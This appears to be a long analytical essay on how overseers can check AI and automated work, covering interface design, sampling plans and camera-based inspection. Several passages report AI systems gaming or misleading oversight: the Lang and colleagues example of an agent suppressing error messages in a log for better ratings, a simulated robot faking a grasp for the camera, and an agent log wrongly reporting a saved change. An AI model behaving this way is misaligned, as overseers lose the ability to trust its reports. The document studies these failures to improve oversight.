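The difference depends largely on how much the checker has to work out before judging the result. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that checking AI-assisted research can take nearly as much effort as doing it. Somebody who reviews a 200-line program has to reconstruct what its author was trying to do, which the author already understands from writing it. Similarly, judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. The checker also can't safely skip steps, because an early mistake may affect everything after it. The effort of checking therefore grows with the depth of the reasoning as well as the length of the work.

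The argument is plausible, but Feng and Liu support it with reasoning rather than measured times. They cite experiments in which people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone only if the people could tell when to rely on the AI. Those experiments concern the quality of the results, so they don't show how long checking takes. The argument also applies only when the checker has to follow the reasoning. For example, someone can check two factors by multiplying them, without knowing how the computer found them.

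Reviewers of GDPval tasks had relatively little to reconstruct, because each task came with full instructions and the necessary files. This may be why reviewing took only about a quarter as long as doing the work. Work inside a company often depends on things that nobody has written down. A developer in Becker and colleagues' study explained that one line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case, but the AI had no access to that information. Translation probably falls between these two cases. Someone correcting a machine translation has to read the original closely, but saves some of the time it takes to find the right words and type them.

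Expertise can raise or lower the ratio of checking time to working time, because experts are faster at both. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best, but a developer using a feature called Git hooks for the first time estimated that the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Beginners may therefore save the most time, but part of that saving may come from weaker checking, since they are less likely to notice when the AI is wrong.

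Fixing errors also takes time, sometimes more than the check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 pieces of code by an AI agent and found that none was ready to use. It estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one, or 26 minutes if the code had passed the project's tests. If a task takes an hour by hand, a 26-minute repair uses up nearly half of the possible time saving, not counting the time for checking.

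Checking times are also hard to compare without knowing how thorough the checks were. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 pieces of AI-written code without telling them who had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only about 68% of them. Some of those rejections may reflect stricter standards or the lack of the usual testing tools, but they still suggest that a second careful reviewer might have decided differently. Likewise, pairs of expert graders in GDPval agreed only 71% of the time, even though each comparison took more than an hour.

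The X-ray example shows that a long check may find few errors. Judging effort by time spent, Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician put in about 90% of the maximum checking effort but detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The 9% figure is very uncertain because it is based on the clinician with AI getting one more case right than the AI alone. To measure thoroughness, researchers need to know which results are wrong and count how many of them the checkers find. Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft experiment came closer to this than most of the timing studies because it recorded how complete each check was as well as how long it took.

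## What is the least an overseer must be shown?

An autopilot is levelling an aircraft off at the end of a climb when the pilot sets a new altitude. Sometimes the aircraft levels off at that altitude, but sometimes it climbs without ever levelling off. The outcome depends on how the new altitude compares with a reference altitude in the autopilot's memory, which no cockpit instrument displays. The same input can therefore produce either result in situations that look identical to the pilot.

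In *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces* (2007), the computer scientist Michael Heymann and the human-factors researcher Asaf Degani offer a way to prevent this kind of surprise. They start from the observation that every interface is a simplified description of a machine. It has to leave out most of what happens inside, so the designer needs to know which omissions are safe.

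They call an interface correct if the user can carry out the specified tasks with the help of the display, the manuals and any training, and succinct if it contains no more information than the user needs to do so. A display that separately indicates every internal state of the machine would usually be correct but rarely succinct.

Three faults can make an interface incorrect:

- In an error state, the interface indicates one mode while the machine is in another.
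- In a restricting state, the user can trigger a change of mode that the interface does not represent.
- In an augmenting state, the interface offers a change that the machine will not make.

### Eight states and five indications

Heymann and Degani analyze a vehicle transmission with eight internal states in three ranges (low, medium and high). Their method shows that the driver needs five indications, two more than the obvious display, which has one for each range. The gearbox below also has eight states and needs five indications, but its shifting rules are invented to keep the working short.

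The driver changes range by pushing a lever up or pulling it down. Within a range, the gearbox shifts between states by itself as the speed changes.

| Current state | Lever up | Lever down |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (low) | M1 | No change |
| L2 (low) | M1 | No change |
| L3 (low) | H1 | No change |
| M1 (medium) | H1 | L1 |
| M2 (medium) | H1 | L3 |
| H1, H2 or H3 (high) | No change | M2 |

The driver has to know the current range and be able to predict the range after any series of lever movements. For simplicity, this assumes that the display updates immediately whenever the gearbox shifts by itself, so the driver doesn't have to predict those shifts.

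Eight states form 28 pairs. A pair is compatible if one indication can stand for both states without ever misleading the driver. The designer finds the compatible pairs by elimination:

1. Eliminate every pair whose states belong to different ranges, since the driver has to know the range. That removes 21 pairs and leaves seven.
2. For each remaining pair, compare where the lever leads. Pushing it up from L1 or L2 selects medium, but from L3 it selects high. L3 therefore needs a different indication from L1 and L2, which removes two more pairs.
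3. Repeat the comparison, because each eliminated pair may eliminate others. Pulling the lever down leads from M1 to L1 and from M2 to L3. Since L1 and L3 need different indications, so do M1 and M2.
4. Stop when a complete pass eliminates nothing. Four pairs survive: L1 with L2, and the three pairs among H1, H2 and H3.

The designer can now merge L1 with L2, and merge the three high states. L3, M1 and M2 each need their own indication, for a total of five indications. Four would not be enough, because L1, L3, M1, M2 and H1 are all incompatible with one another.

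The third step is easy to miss. A driver in medium who pulls the lever down will always reach low. But a driver who then pushes it back up will return to medium if they started in M1, or end up in high if they started in M2.

The three-range display fails because a driver who sees "low" can't tell whether pushing the lever up will select medium or high. If the driver expects medium and the gearbox is in L3, the driver will be surprised, as the pilot was. Training can't fix this, because a driver who has learned that L3 leads straight to high still can't tell from the display when the gearbox is in L3.

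An experienced driver might learn to recognise L3 from the sound of the engine. The driver would then be relying on the sound for information the display is meant to give, so it would be worth testing whether the sound is still audible with the radio on.

### From operating a machine to checking its work

Heymann and Degani wrote about operating machines, but their idea also applies to checking finished work. The designer lists the job's possible outcomes, instead of a machine's states, and sorts them into right and wrong. A display is sufficient for checking only if every right outcome looks different on it from every wrong one.

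*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. If two situations look identical to an observer, any verdict based only on what the observer perceives must be the same for both. The proof takes one line and applies to a clerk, a computer program or a committee.

Suppose the clerk's screen shows the supplier and total from each ledger entry next to those on the invoice, but no account code. If the software files an invoice for a laptop repair under new equipment instead of repairs, the entry is wrong, but the screen looks the same as it would if the entry were right.

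Imagine that ten of the 200 entries have the wrong code but are otherwise correct. The clerk can approve all 200 and let ten errors through, reject all 200, including 190 good ones, or reject some at random. It wouldn't help to study the screen for longer, give the job to a more senior accountant, or ask a second clerk to look at the same screen. Mahran shows that an extra observer lets a group distinguish more situations only if that observer can tell apart two situations that nobody in the group already could.

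The same screen is enough to find a wrong supplier or amount in a single entry. If the company didn't care about account codes, the screen could leave them out, just as it can leave out the supplier's telephone number. The information the clerk needs therefore depends on the specification as well as the software.

Adding the code to the screen would make the two outcomes look different, but the clerk might still not know which was right. To tell, the clerk would also need the description of the purchase and the company's coding rules. Meeting the rule about right and wrong outcomes is therefore necessary for a reliable check, but it may not be enough.

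The list of possible outcomes has to include those in which the software marks an entry incorrectly. Taken literally, succinctness would reduce the display to two indications, "right" and "wrong". A green tick beside each good entry would be enough if it never appeared beside a bad one, but a company with software that reliable wouldn't need a clerk to check the entries.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to change a dimension in an engineering design file. The log records that the agent saved the file successfully, but the dimension is still 1.5 mm. The log would look the same if the agent had made the change, so an overseer can't tell from it whether the dimension is correct. Reading the dimension back from the saved file would show that it hadn't changed.

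Sometimes the specification also covers how the machine did the work. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) constructs two records of an AI agent booking a trip. Both end with the same itinerary and price, but in one the agent bought a nonrefundable ticket without the required approval. Someone who sees only the itinerary and receipt can check whether the trip is suitable, but not whether the agent was allowed to buy the ticket.

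Partial records of a process may not be enough to check it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) examines groups of AI agents that share information, for example about an approval that somebody has since withdrawn. When some records were removed, pairs of runs, one that followed the rules and one that broke them, left identical evidence. Restoring the records made it possible to tell the runs apart in nearly all of these pairs, which better reasoning about the incomplete records could not have done.

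*Beyond Corrected Memory* also allows a third verdict, "undetermined", for cases where the evidence is insufficient. This seems worth copying, because a clerk whose screen has only "approve" and "reject" buttons can't report that they lack the information to choose.

### Showing less, or waiting longer

Engineers who diagnose faults in machines use almost the same rule. According to *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), an observer can't reliably diagnose a fault if a faulty run and a fault-free run can leave identical traces, no matter how long the machine keeps running after the fault.

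Some faults become visible only later. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) counts a fault as detectable if the observations will rule out every fault-free explanation within some limited delay. A ledger that is missing an invoice may look normal today, but the supplier will probably send a reminder next month. Waiting for that reminder is reasonable if late payment does little harm, but waiting is a bad way to find a payment to a fraudster, who has no reason to get in touch.

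Diagnosis engineers also look for the smallest set of sensors that will reveal a fault, since each sensor takes energy to run and time to read. The best set can change as evidence comes in. In an example from *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* (2010), there is no fault unless event b follows event a, so an observer needs to watch only for a at first, and for b only after a has occurred.

A screen for checking invoices could work in a similar way. If the company files everything from its electricity supplier under one code, the clerk can check the code from the supplier's name alone. An office-supply shop may sell both paper and computers, so for its invoices the clerk also needs to see what the company bought. The minimum the clerk needs therefore varies by invoice, and a screen that always shows the same facts will show too much for some invoices or too little for others.

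### What a partial view can reveal

Overseers often have to judge work after seeing only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce what they prefer.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log. Lang and colleagues assign points to the possible results, with r as an extra penalty for hiding a failure:

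| What the agent does after installing the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA successfully | A success message | 11 |
| Tries and fails, with errors visible | An error message | −4 |
| Tries and fails, with errors hidden | Nothing | −4 − r |
| Does not try | Nothing | 1 |

An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a hidden failure, the log is worth q(−4 − r) + (1 − q) × 1, or 1 − q(5 + r). That is better than the −4 for a visible failure whenever q is less than 5/(5 + r).

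Suppose that r is 5, so that hiding a failure adds a penalty as large as the one for failing. An evaluator who thinks there is a 40% chance that a silent log hides a failure gives that log −3 points, but gives an honest error message −4. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though the evaluator is suspicious and strongly dislikes the practice. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent earns better ratings by increasing how much the evaluator overestimates its work.

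A more suspicious evaluator would stop the agent from hiding errors here, but too much suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the CUDA installation has less than a one-in-three chance of success, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. A very suspicious evaluator would take the lack of CUDA messages in the log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent therefore gets better ratings by attempting the installation with all messages visible, even though it will probably fail. This is called overjustification: the agent does worse work to keep the evaluator from underrating it.

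In this case, the agent wouldn't learn to stop after the drivers, however suspicious the evaluator was. If it tries to install CUDA with errors hidden, a failure looks the same as not trying and a success looks better, so trying always has a higher expected rating than stopping. The evaluator needs either more information or an agent with fewer options. If the agent couldn't suppress error messages, the evaluator could infer from a log with no CUDA messages that it hadn't tried, and the existing log would be enough.

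Lang and colleagues prove that the two problems are general. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, and neither the best-rated behaviour nor the truly best behaviour is best by both standards, then the best-rated behaviour involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem applies when training fully succeeds in maximizing ratings, so an agent that has had little training may behave differently.

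Someone who sees only part of the work can still judge correctly how often things go wrong. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows how an AI assistant chooses its actions, and how those actions affect the world, can form calibrated beliefs from incomplete observations. Beliefs are calibrated if, for example, events given a 5% probability happen 5% of the time. The result holds even if the assistant deliberately withholds information, which makes the person less certain but doesn't mislead them.

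A clerk who knows that the software gets 5% of account codes wrong can expect about ten errors in 200 entries, even if the screen doesn't show the codes. But the clerk can't tell which entries are wrong. Knowing the error rate may be enough to decide whether to keep using the software, but not whether to approve a particular entry.

Lang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a perfectly rational evaluator who knew exactly how an agent behaved could give correct feedback on average without watching anything. But real overseers are usually trying to find out how the machine behaves. The clerk's 5%, for example, has to be based on evidence such as a complete check of some earlier entries.

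### When the trainer knows what the evaluator missed

Someone who knows what a misled evaluator believed can sometimes correct for the evaluator's error. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations with artificial evaluators. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three of the four, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

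The correction can't supply information that the ratings don't contain. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The evaluator has to give both cases the same rating, so the ratings show how much the evaluator values the mixture of cases the log suggests, but not how much they value each case. More ratings of the same logs wouldn't change that. A partial view doesn't always leave this gap, since the ratings did contain enough information in a similar example with a different package.

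These results come from a model in which evaluators assign probabilities to complete sequences of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that people judge work by a few features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security hole.

An overseer can see everything and still miss the problem. In one example, an evaluator reads four pieces of code in full but doesn't notice that one contains a security hole. The ratings would be the same whether the evaluator liked security holes or hated them, so an AI system that learned from the ratings might even conclude that security holes are good.

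Adding a fifth piece of code, with a security hole that the evaluator does recognise, solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives it 2 points, and gives 10 points to code that seems identical apart from the hole. The evaluator must then value the hole at −8 points. If the trainer knows that the 10-point code also contains a hole, the trainer can correct its score to 2 without the evaluator having to find the hole they overlooked.

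The weakness is that the trainer has to know what the evaluator overlooked, and an overseer's employer will seldom know this without checking the work some other way. The example also shows that the rule about right and wrong outcomes is stricter in practice, because the outcomes have to look different to the person checking them. Two programs can differ on the screen and still look equally safe to someone who doesn't recognise the security hole in one of them, just as a robot hand in front of a ball can appear on camera to be holding it.

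### Where the method stops working

Heymann and Degani's method needs a complete model of the machine, and such models quickly become large. A machine with 30 on-off settings can have more than a billion states, which form over 500 quadrillion pairs. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe this growth as a major obstacle to analysing interfaces by exhaustive search, although some techniques group states or search only some of them. They also warn that if the model doesn't match the real machine, the analysis may report false problems or miss real ones.

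The method also assumes that the machine is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. AI agents often choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to different results. Nobody has a complete list of the states an AI agent can be in, either.

Checking finished work is easier in this respect, because the designer needs only a list of possible outcomes, not a model of how the machine produces them. A ledger entry has only four parts, so the designer can consider what the screen would look like if each were wrong, without knowing anything about the software. Nobody can list every possible outcome for a long report or a large program, so nobody can prove in this way that a display for checking one is sufficient.

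A designer can still prove that a display is insufficient by finding one right and one wrong outcome that look the same on it. For each error the company discovered in the past year, the designer could check whether the overseer's screen would have looked any different without it. This test takes little work, and I expect many approval screens would fail it, but it covers only the kinds of error already found.

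The method also needs an agreed specification. When accountants disagree about an account code, the designer can't sort the outcomes into right and wrong until the company makes a rule.

Finally, the method determines what information a display contains, but not whether anyone will use it. A screen that shows £1,450 in the ledger and £1,540 on the invoice passes the test for a wrong amount, even if the clerk reads both numbers and misses the difference. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) has the same limitation. It selects what to display by calculating which parts of a system's state a user could reconstruct and predict, and it assumes that the user will make sense of the information. Experiments are needed to find out whether real overseers do.

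## How many items have to be checked?

A clerk who takes two minutes to compare a ledger entry with its invoice needs almost seven hours to check a batch of 200 entries. Checking a sample takes much less time and can show whether the batch as a whole is good enough to accept, but not whether any particular unchecked entry is right.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose that 10 of the 200 entries are wrong and the clerk picks entries at random. The chance that the first one is good is 190/200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are good, so the chance for the second is 189/199, and so on. The chance that n picks are all good is the product of n such fractions:

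190/200 × 189/199 × … × (191 − n)/(201 − n)

After 50 picks the product is 5.2%, and after 51 it is 4.9%. The clerk therefore has to check 51 entries for a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad one. The number rises steeply when fewer entries are wrong:

| Bad entries among 200 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 27 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 1 | 190 |

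To find a single bad entry, the clerk might as well check them all.

The number of items that have to be checked depends little on the size of the batch when the batch is large. If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is about (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, this chance falls below 5% after 59 picks, whether the batch has 20,000 entries or two million. Sampling therefore saves far more work in large batches than in small ones.

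On average, a clerk who makes 51 checks will find only two or three of the ten bad entries. The figures assume that the clerk recognises every bad entry on sight. A clerk who notices only four out of five would need 64 checks instead of 51. The clerk still has to look for missing invoices separately, using the mailroom's numbers.

### What a clean sample proves

If the clerk finds no errors in n checks, the error rate is probably low but may not be zero. The rule of three puts its upper limit at about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who reads 20 pages without finding a typo and can estimate that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 pages without a typo, the limit falls to 1.5%.

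The rule comes from finding the error rate p at which a sample of n items has a 5% chance of containing no errors, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high for small samples, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30. They wanted surgeons to remember it when somebody reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only complication rates above about 6%.

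Treating the upper limit as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the event. Suppose the software made 20 errors in 10,000 invoices last year, and the clerk now finds none in a sample of 20. The rule of three gives a limit of 15%, or 30 bad entries a month, but last year's record suggests fewer than one. Hiring someone to correct 30 entries a month would be a mistake, though last year's record is a good guide only if neither the software nor the invoices have changed much.

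### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories had to decide how many items to check long before offices did. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. In this approach, called acceptance sampling, a plan specifies how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow before rejecting the batch.

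The producer's risk is the chance that a plan rejects a satisfactory batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts an unsatisfactory one. To calculate these risks, somebody has to decide which error rates are satisfactory and which are not. Suppose the company would tolerate two bad entries in 200 but not ten, and the clerk checks every entry in a rejected batch.

| Plan | Consumer's risk (ten bad entries) | Producer's risk (two bad entries) | Average checks when two entries are bad |
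|---|---|---|---|
| Check 51 and accept if none is wrong | 4.9% | 45% | 117 |
| Check 78 and accept if at most one is wrong | 4.9% | 15% | 96 |

The first plan uses a smaller sample, but it rejects nearly half of the satisfactory batches, and the clerk then has to check the other 149 entries in each. The larger sample protects the company equally well and takes less work overall if most batches are good.

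*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains sampling plans that the Bell telephone companies had used to cut inspection costs. Many users instead fix the risks of accepting a bad batch and rejecting a good one, then look for a plan that meets them. Hald (1978) argues in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes* that this makes sense only if the risks depend on batch size and the other quantities in the problem. That seems right, since a 5% chance of accepting a bad batch does much more damage when the batch has 20,000 entries than when it has 200.

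The current international standard is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its sampling plans are based on an acceptance quality limit, a target for the producer's average quality. The threat of rejection is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to meet that target. The plans also limit the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional bad batch. ISO intends the standard for maintenance records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured parts, so a company could apply it to a ledger. Anyone using the standard should watch for corrections, because Vandenbemden (2026) reports that ISO's editors introduced several errors into the text.

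The pressure doesn't work on software, though. A factory may take more care after a customer returns a delivery, but a program will keep making the same mistakes unless somebody changes it. Rejecting its work improves quality only if someone who can correct the program learns of the rejection and has a reason to act on it.

### How often to look at work that never stops

A chemical plant doesn't produce its work in batches, so the overseer has to decide how often to look. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders suggested an answer based on a theorem about signals. If the fastest component of a signal goes through W cycles per second, an observer has to sample it at least 2W times per second to reconstruct it. For example, if a tank warms up and cools down once a day, someone who reads the thermometer only at noon each day gets the same reading every time and may conclude that the temperature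 never changes.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested the idea. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, which is close to the prediction. In later experiments with six dials, the rate was 0.18 + 0.61W, so the students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theory requires and at the slowest more than three times as often. They may have kept going back to the slow dials because they forgot what the pointers showed.

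Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and modern eye-tracking equipment. The overall pattern was very similar, but people didn't look at regular intervals. Whether they looked at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving. This makes sense for an overseer who only has to notice when a reading crosses a limit, since they don't need to check a pointer as soon if it is far from the limit. A later replication, *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), found that how much a dial stands out also affects how much attention it gets, which helps only if the most noticeable dials are the important ones.

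Senders' rule leaves out what the supervisor gives up by looking and what they gain from it. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, added both. The supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available, and the method calculates how long to wait before the next look to get the highest payoff.

In a simplified example of the trade-off, each look costs £4 of the supervisor's time. The process loses nothing just after a reset, but it then drifts, and its hourly loss rises by £2 every hour. If the supervisor looks every T hours, the drift costs T² pounds over that time, or an average of T pounds per hour, and looking costs 4/T pounds per hour.

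| Time between looks | Cost of looking per hour | Cost of drift per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £4 | £1 | £5 |
| 2 hours | £2 | £2 | £4 |
| 4 hours | £1 | £4 | £5 |

If each check costs £4, the best interval between checks is two hours. If each check cost £16, the best interval would be four hours, so quadrupling the cost only doubles the time between checks.

*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) reports an experiment on a similar task in which people tended to avoid long intervals between looks, even when a long interval was the best choice. They wasted effort by looking too often, whereas critics usually accuse overseers of looking too rarely.

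Missing a fault doesn't prove that a supervisor was complacent, though that is the usual accusation. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would. In the example above, a supervisor who looks every two hours is looking as often as they should, but will miss 11 out of 12 faults that last ten minutes. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacency "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". If missing a ten-minute fault is unacceptable, the supervisor needs an alarm.

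*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of standard to earlier data from a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. People whose automation was consistently and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. According to the model, the best way to divide their attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. It would be risky to apply that finding to other jobs, because in Sheridan's approach the best interval between checks depends on how quickly the process drifts and how much harm the drift does.

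An overseer of finished work has an advantage here, because a wrong ledger entry stays wrong until somebody looks at it.

### Faulty rules and rare disasters

A tired typist's ten mistakes will probably be scattered through the ledger, but ten mistakes by software may all come from one faulty rule, such as reading the subtotal on Harlow Printing's invoices as the total. A random sample of 51 entries is equally likely to include at least one mistake in either case, because the clerk's picks don't depend on where the errors are. But a clerk who saves time by checking the first 51 entries will miss all ten of the software's mistakes if Harlow's entries come near the end.

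Identical errors are easier to correct once somebody finds one. A clerk who sees that a Harlow total is wrong can look up every other Harlow entry, but a typist's mistake is much less help in finding the next one.

The bigger difficulty is that software can change suddenly. A typist might make ten errors every month, while a program makes none for nine months and then, after a bad update, gets 100 out of 200 entries wrong. Both make 100 errors over ten months. Clean samples from the first nine months can't reveal the program's errors in the tenth, but five random checks that month would give the clerk a 97% chance of finding one. Five checks every month would therefore protect the company from a bad update better than one large sample every year. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard added procedures for skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors leave out some batches when earlier ones have been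 good. This looks risky for software, because an update can spoil a batch that inspectors skip.

Some rules also apply so rarely that a clean sample may not test them. If the sample had no refunds, the rule of three gives no useful limit on the software's errors in refunds, however many ordinary invoices the clerk checked.

Sampling can't practically catch errors that are rare but very costly. If one entry in 10,000 sends a large payment to a fraudster, the clerk would have to check about 30,000 entries to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, and a company with 200 invoices a month would need twelve and a half years to receive that many. Checking every change to a supplier's bank details makes more sense.

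### Choosing which entries to check

Random selection gives every entry the same chance of being checked, so it works reasonably well even when the company doesn't know where the errors are. It is also the simplest way to estimate the overall error rate.

Stratified selection means dividing the entries into groups and picking some at random from each. Suppose that the 200 invoices fall into ten groups of 20 by type of supplier, and that a faulty rule causes errors in half of one group. If the clerk checks four entries from each group, 40 in all, the chance of finding an error is 96%, compared with 90% for 40 random picks from the whole ledger. If each group had one error instead, the grouped sample would have an 89% chance, so the clerk loses very little by grouping. The benefit depends on choosing groups where the software's errors are likely to cluster.

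Risk-based selection starts with the entries where errors are likely to lose the most money. A £20,000 entry with a 1% chance of being wrong puts £200 at risk on average, while a £50 entry with a 10% chance puts £5 at risk. If both take two minutes to check, the clerk should start with the first. This is the only practical way to catch most of the rare, expensive errors, but the errors it finds don't show how common errors are in the rest of the ledger. Also, a fraudster who learns that the clerk checks every invoice above £10,000 can avoid the check by sending three invoices for £9,000 each.

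The clerk could also check the entries to which the software gives the lowest confidence scores. This works if wrong entries get lower scores than right ones, even if all the scores are far too high. If every entry has the same score, the scores can't help the clerk choose, even if they are calibrated.

Suppose the clerk checks the 40 entries with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to errors, those 40 would contain about two of the ten bad entries. If they contain eight, the clerk finds four times as many bad entries for the same amount of checking. The other two remain among the 160 entries with higher scores.

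A faulty rule can easily produce errors with high confidence scores, because the software detects nothing unusual about the invoice. A score may also cover only part of the job. Software can give a high score to its reading of £1,450 and still enter the same invoice twice.

A clerk who checks only low-scoring entries will never find out how many high-scoring ones are wrong, so some checks should go to a random sample of those. If two of the 160 high-scoring entries are wrong, a random check of 30 has only a 34% chance of finding at least one. Over a year of similar months, checking 30 a month would turn up four or five errors, enough to show that a high score does not guarantee a correct entry.

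## What can pictures and sensors prove about physical work?

A clerk can check a ledger entry against the invoice, but someone checking physical work from another room often has only a picture, which may not show what they need to know.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind in which people helped train AI systems by comparing short video clips of their behaviour. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead. From the camera's angle this looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved.

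The picture did not show depth. An object's apparent width depends on its actual width divided by its distance from the camera, so a 5 cm ball at 50 cm looks as wide as a 6 cm ball at 60 cm. An evaluator who doesn't know the ball's exact size can't easily tell whether it is in the hand or 10 cm behind it. Since a real grasp and a fake one looked alike, more careful evaluators would not have helped much.

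The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too, because it would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. OpenAI rightly says only that the lines addressed "this particular problem". If the hand and the object are at the same distance, there is no gap between them, but the hand could still be touching the object without gripping it.

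### The right part in the wrong position

A picture can also be inadequate when nothing blocks the view. A photograph of a gearbox may clearly show that a worker has used the right gear, but not whether the gear is all the way in. *INSPECT* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate claims that need different evidence. To identify a gear, the checker has to see what distinguishes it from similar gears, while confirming that a cover is properly seated requires seeing its edges, any gap around it and the places where it touches the housing. A camera directly above a gear might show its teeth clearly enough to count but miss a 2 mm gap underneath.

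Their system chooses where a robot should move its camera to check a particular claim. It learns from recordings of people who assemble things while wearing smart glasses. Sometimes the software can't tell at first whether a claim is true but can a moment later, and the recording shows what new evidence appeared. The robot can learn where to look from that moment only if the evidence appeared because the view changed. If the worker pushed a gear into the gearbox, the later picture shows the gearbox in a different state, so the system doesn't use it to learn about viewpoints.

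Wen and colleagues tested the system on photographs of 22 partly assembled gearboxes, each taken from six angles. Each of the 132 photographs was the starting picture for one trial. The system had to choose an angle without seeing the other five pictures, and two people judged whether the chosen picture was enough to decide the claim. The starting picture was enough in 46 trials (34.8%) and the system's choice in 55 (41.7%). A different angle picked at random was enough in 35.0% of trials on average, so changing the angle made little difference unless the choice was guided.

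Every gearbox had at least one angle from which a person could tell whether the claim was true, so photographing each gearbox from all six angles would always have produced a good enough picture. For parts on a fixed inspection stand, that seems simpler than teaching a robot to choose an angle. Choosing well matters more when moving the camera is slow, or when an overseer would have to look through thousands of extra pictures.

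The software that checked claims about the gearboxes didn't judge more of them correctly after the camera moved, even though people found the new pictures more useful.

In a second test, on recordings of people assembling angle grinders, letting the system move to a new view raised the share of correct decisions from 50.6% to 54.3% of 1,068 trials. The system moved only in the 82 trials where the software could not decide from the first view. The software then decided correctly in 40 of these trials and wrongly in 29, and remained undecided in 13. If a wrong decision does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, it would have been better to leave all 82 undecided and ask a person.

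Wen and colleagues also gave a small general-purpose vision model, Qwen3-VL, 20 pictures that contradicted a claim about an assembly. It detected none of the contradictions, while their own specialised software detected 11. Larger models may do much better, but a company shouldn't assume that a model that can name the parts can also check the assembly.

### Overlap, contact and movement

General-purpose AI models can now control real robot arms, so they have to judge from pictures whether their own actions worked. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could control two arms in 16 household tasks, such as nesting cups and wiping a whiteboard. The model received colour images from one fixed camera and a camera on each wrist, but no depth images or contact-force measurements. It completed 45.8% of the real-world trials.

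The written guidance for the real robot includes a rule that would have applied to the simulated hand of 2017: "Do not infer physical insertion or contact from image overlap alone." If a charger's prongs cover the holes of a socket in an image, they may be inside the holes, just above them or well in front of them. Under the guidance, the model should compare views from several cameras and, if necessary, move the idle arm to get a better view from its wrist camera.

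It also recommends testing a grasp by moving the object, because a closed gripper doesn't show that the robot is holding anything. If the robot raises its hand slightly and the object rises too, the robot probably has hold of it, but if the object stays on the table, it doesn't. This test would have exposed the fake grasp even with a single camera and no white lines. It needs some care, because lifting a badly held glass may break it.

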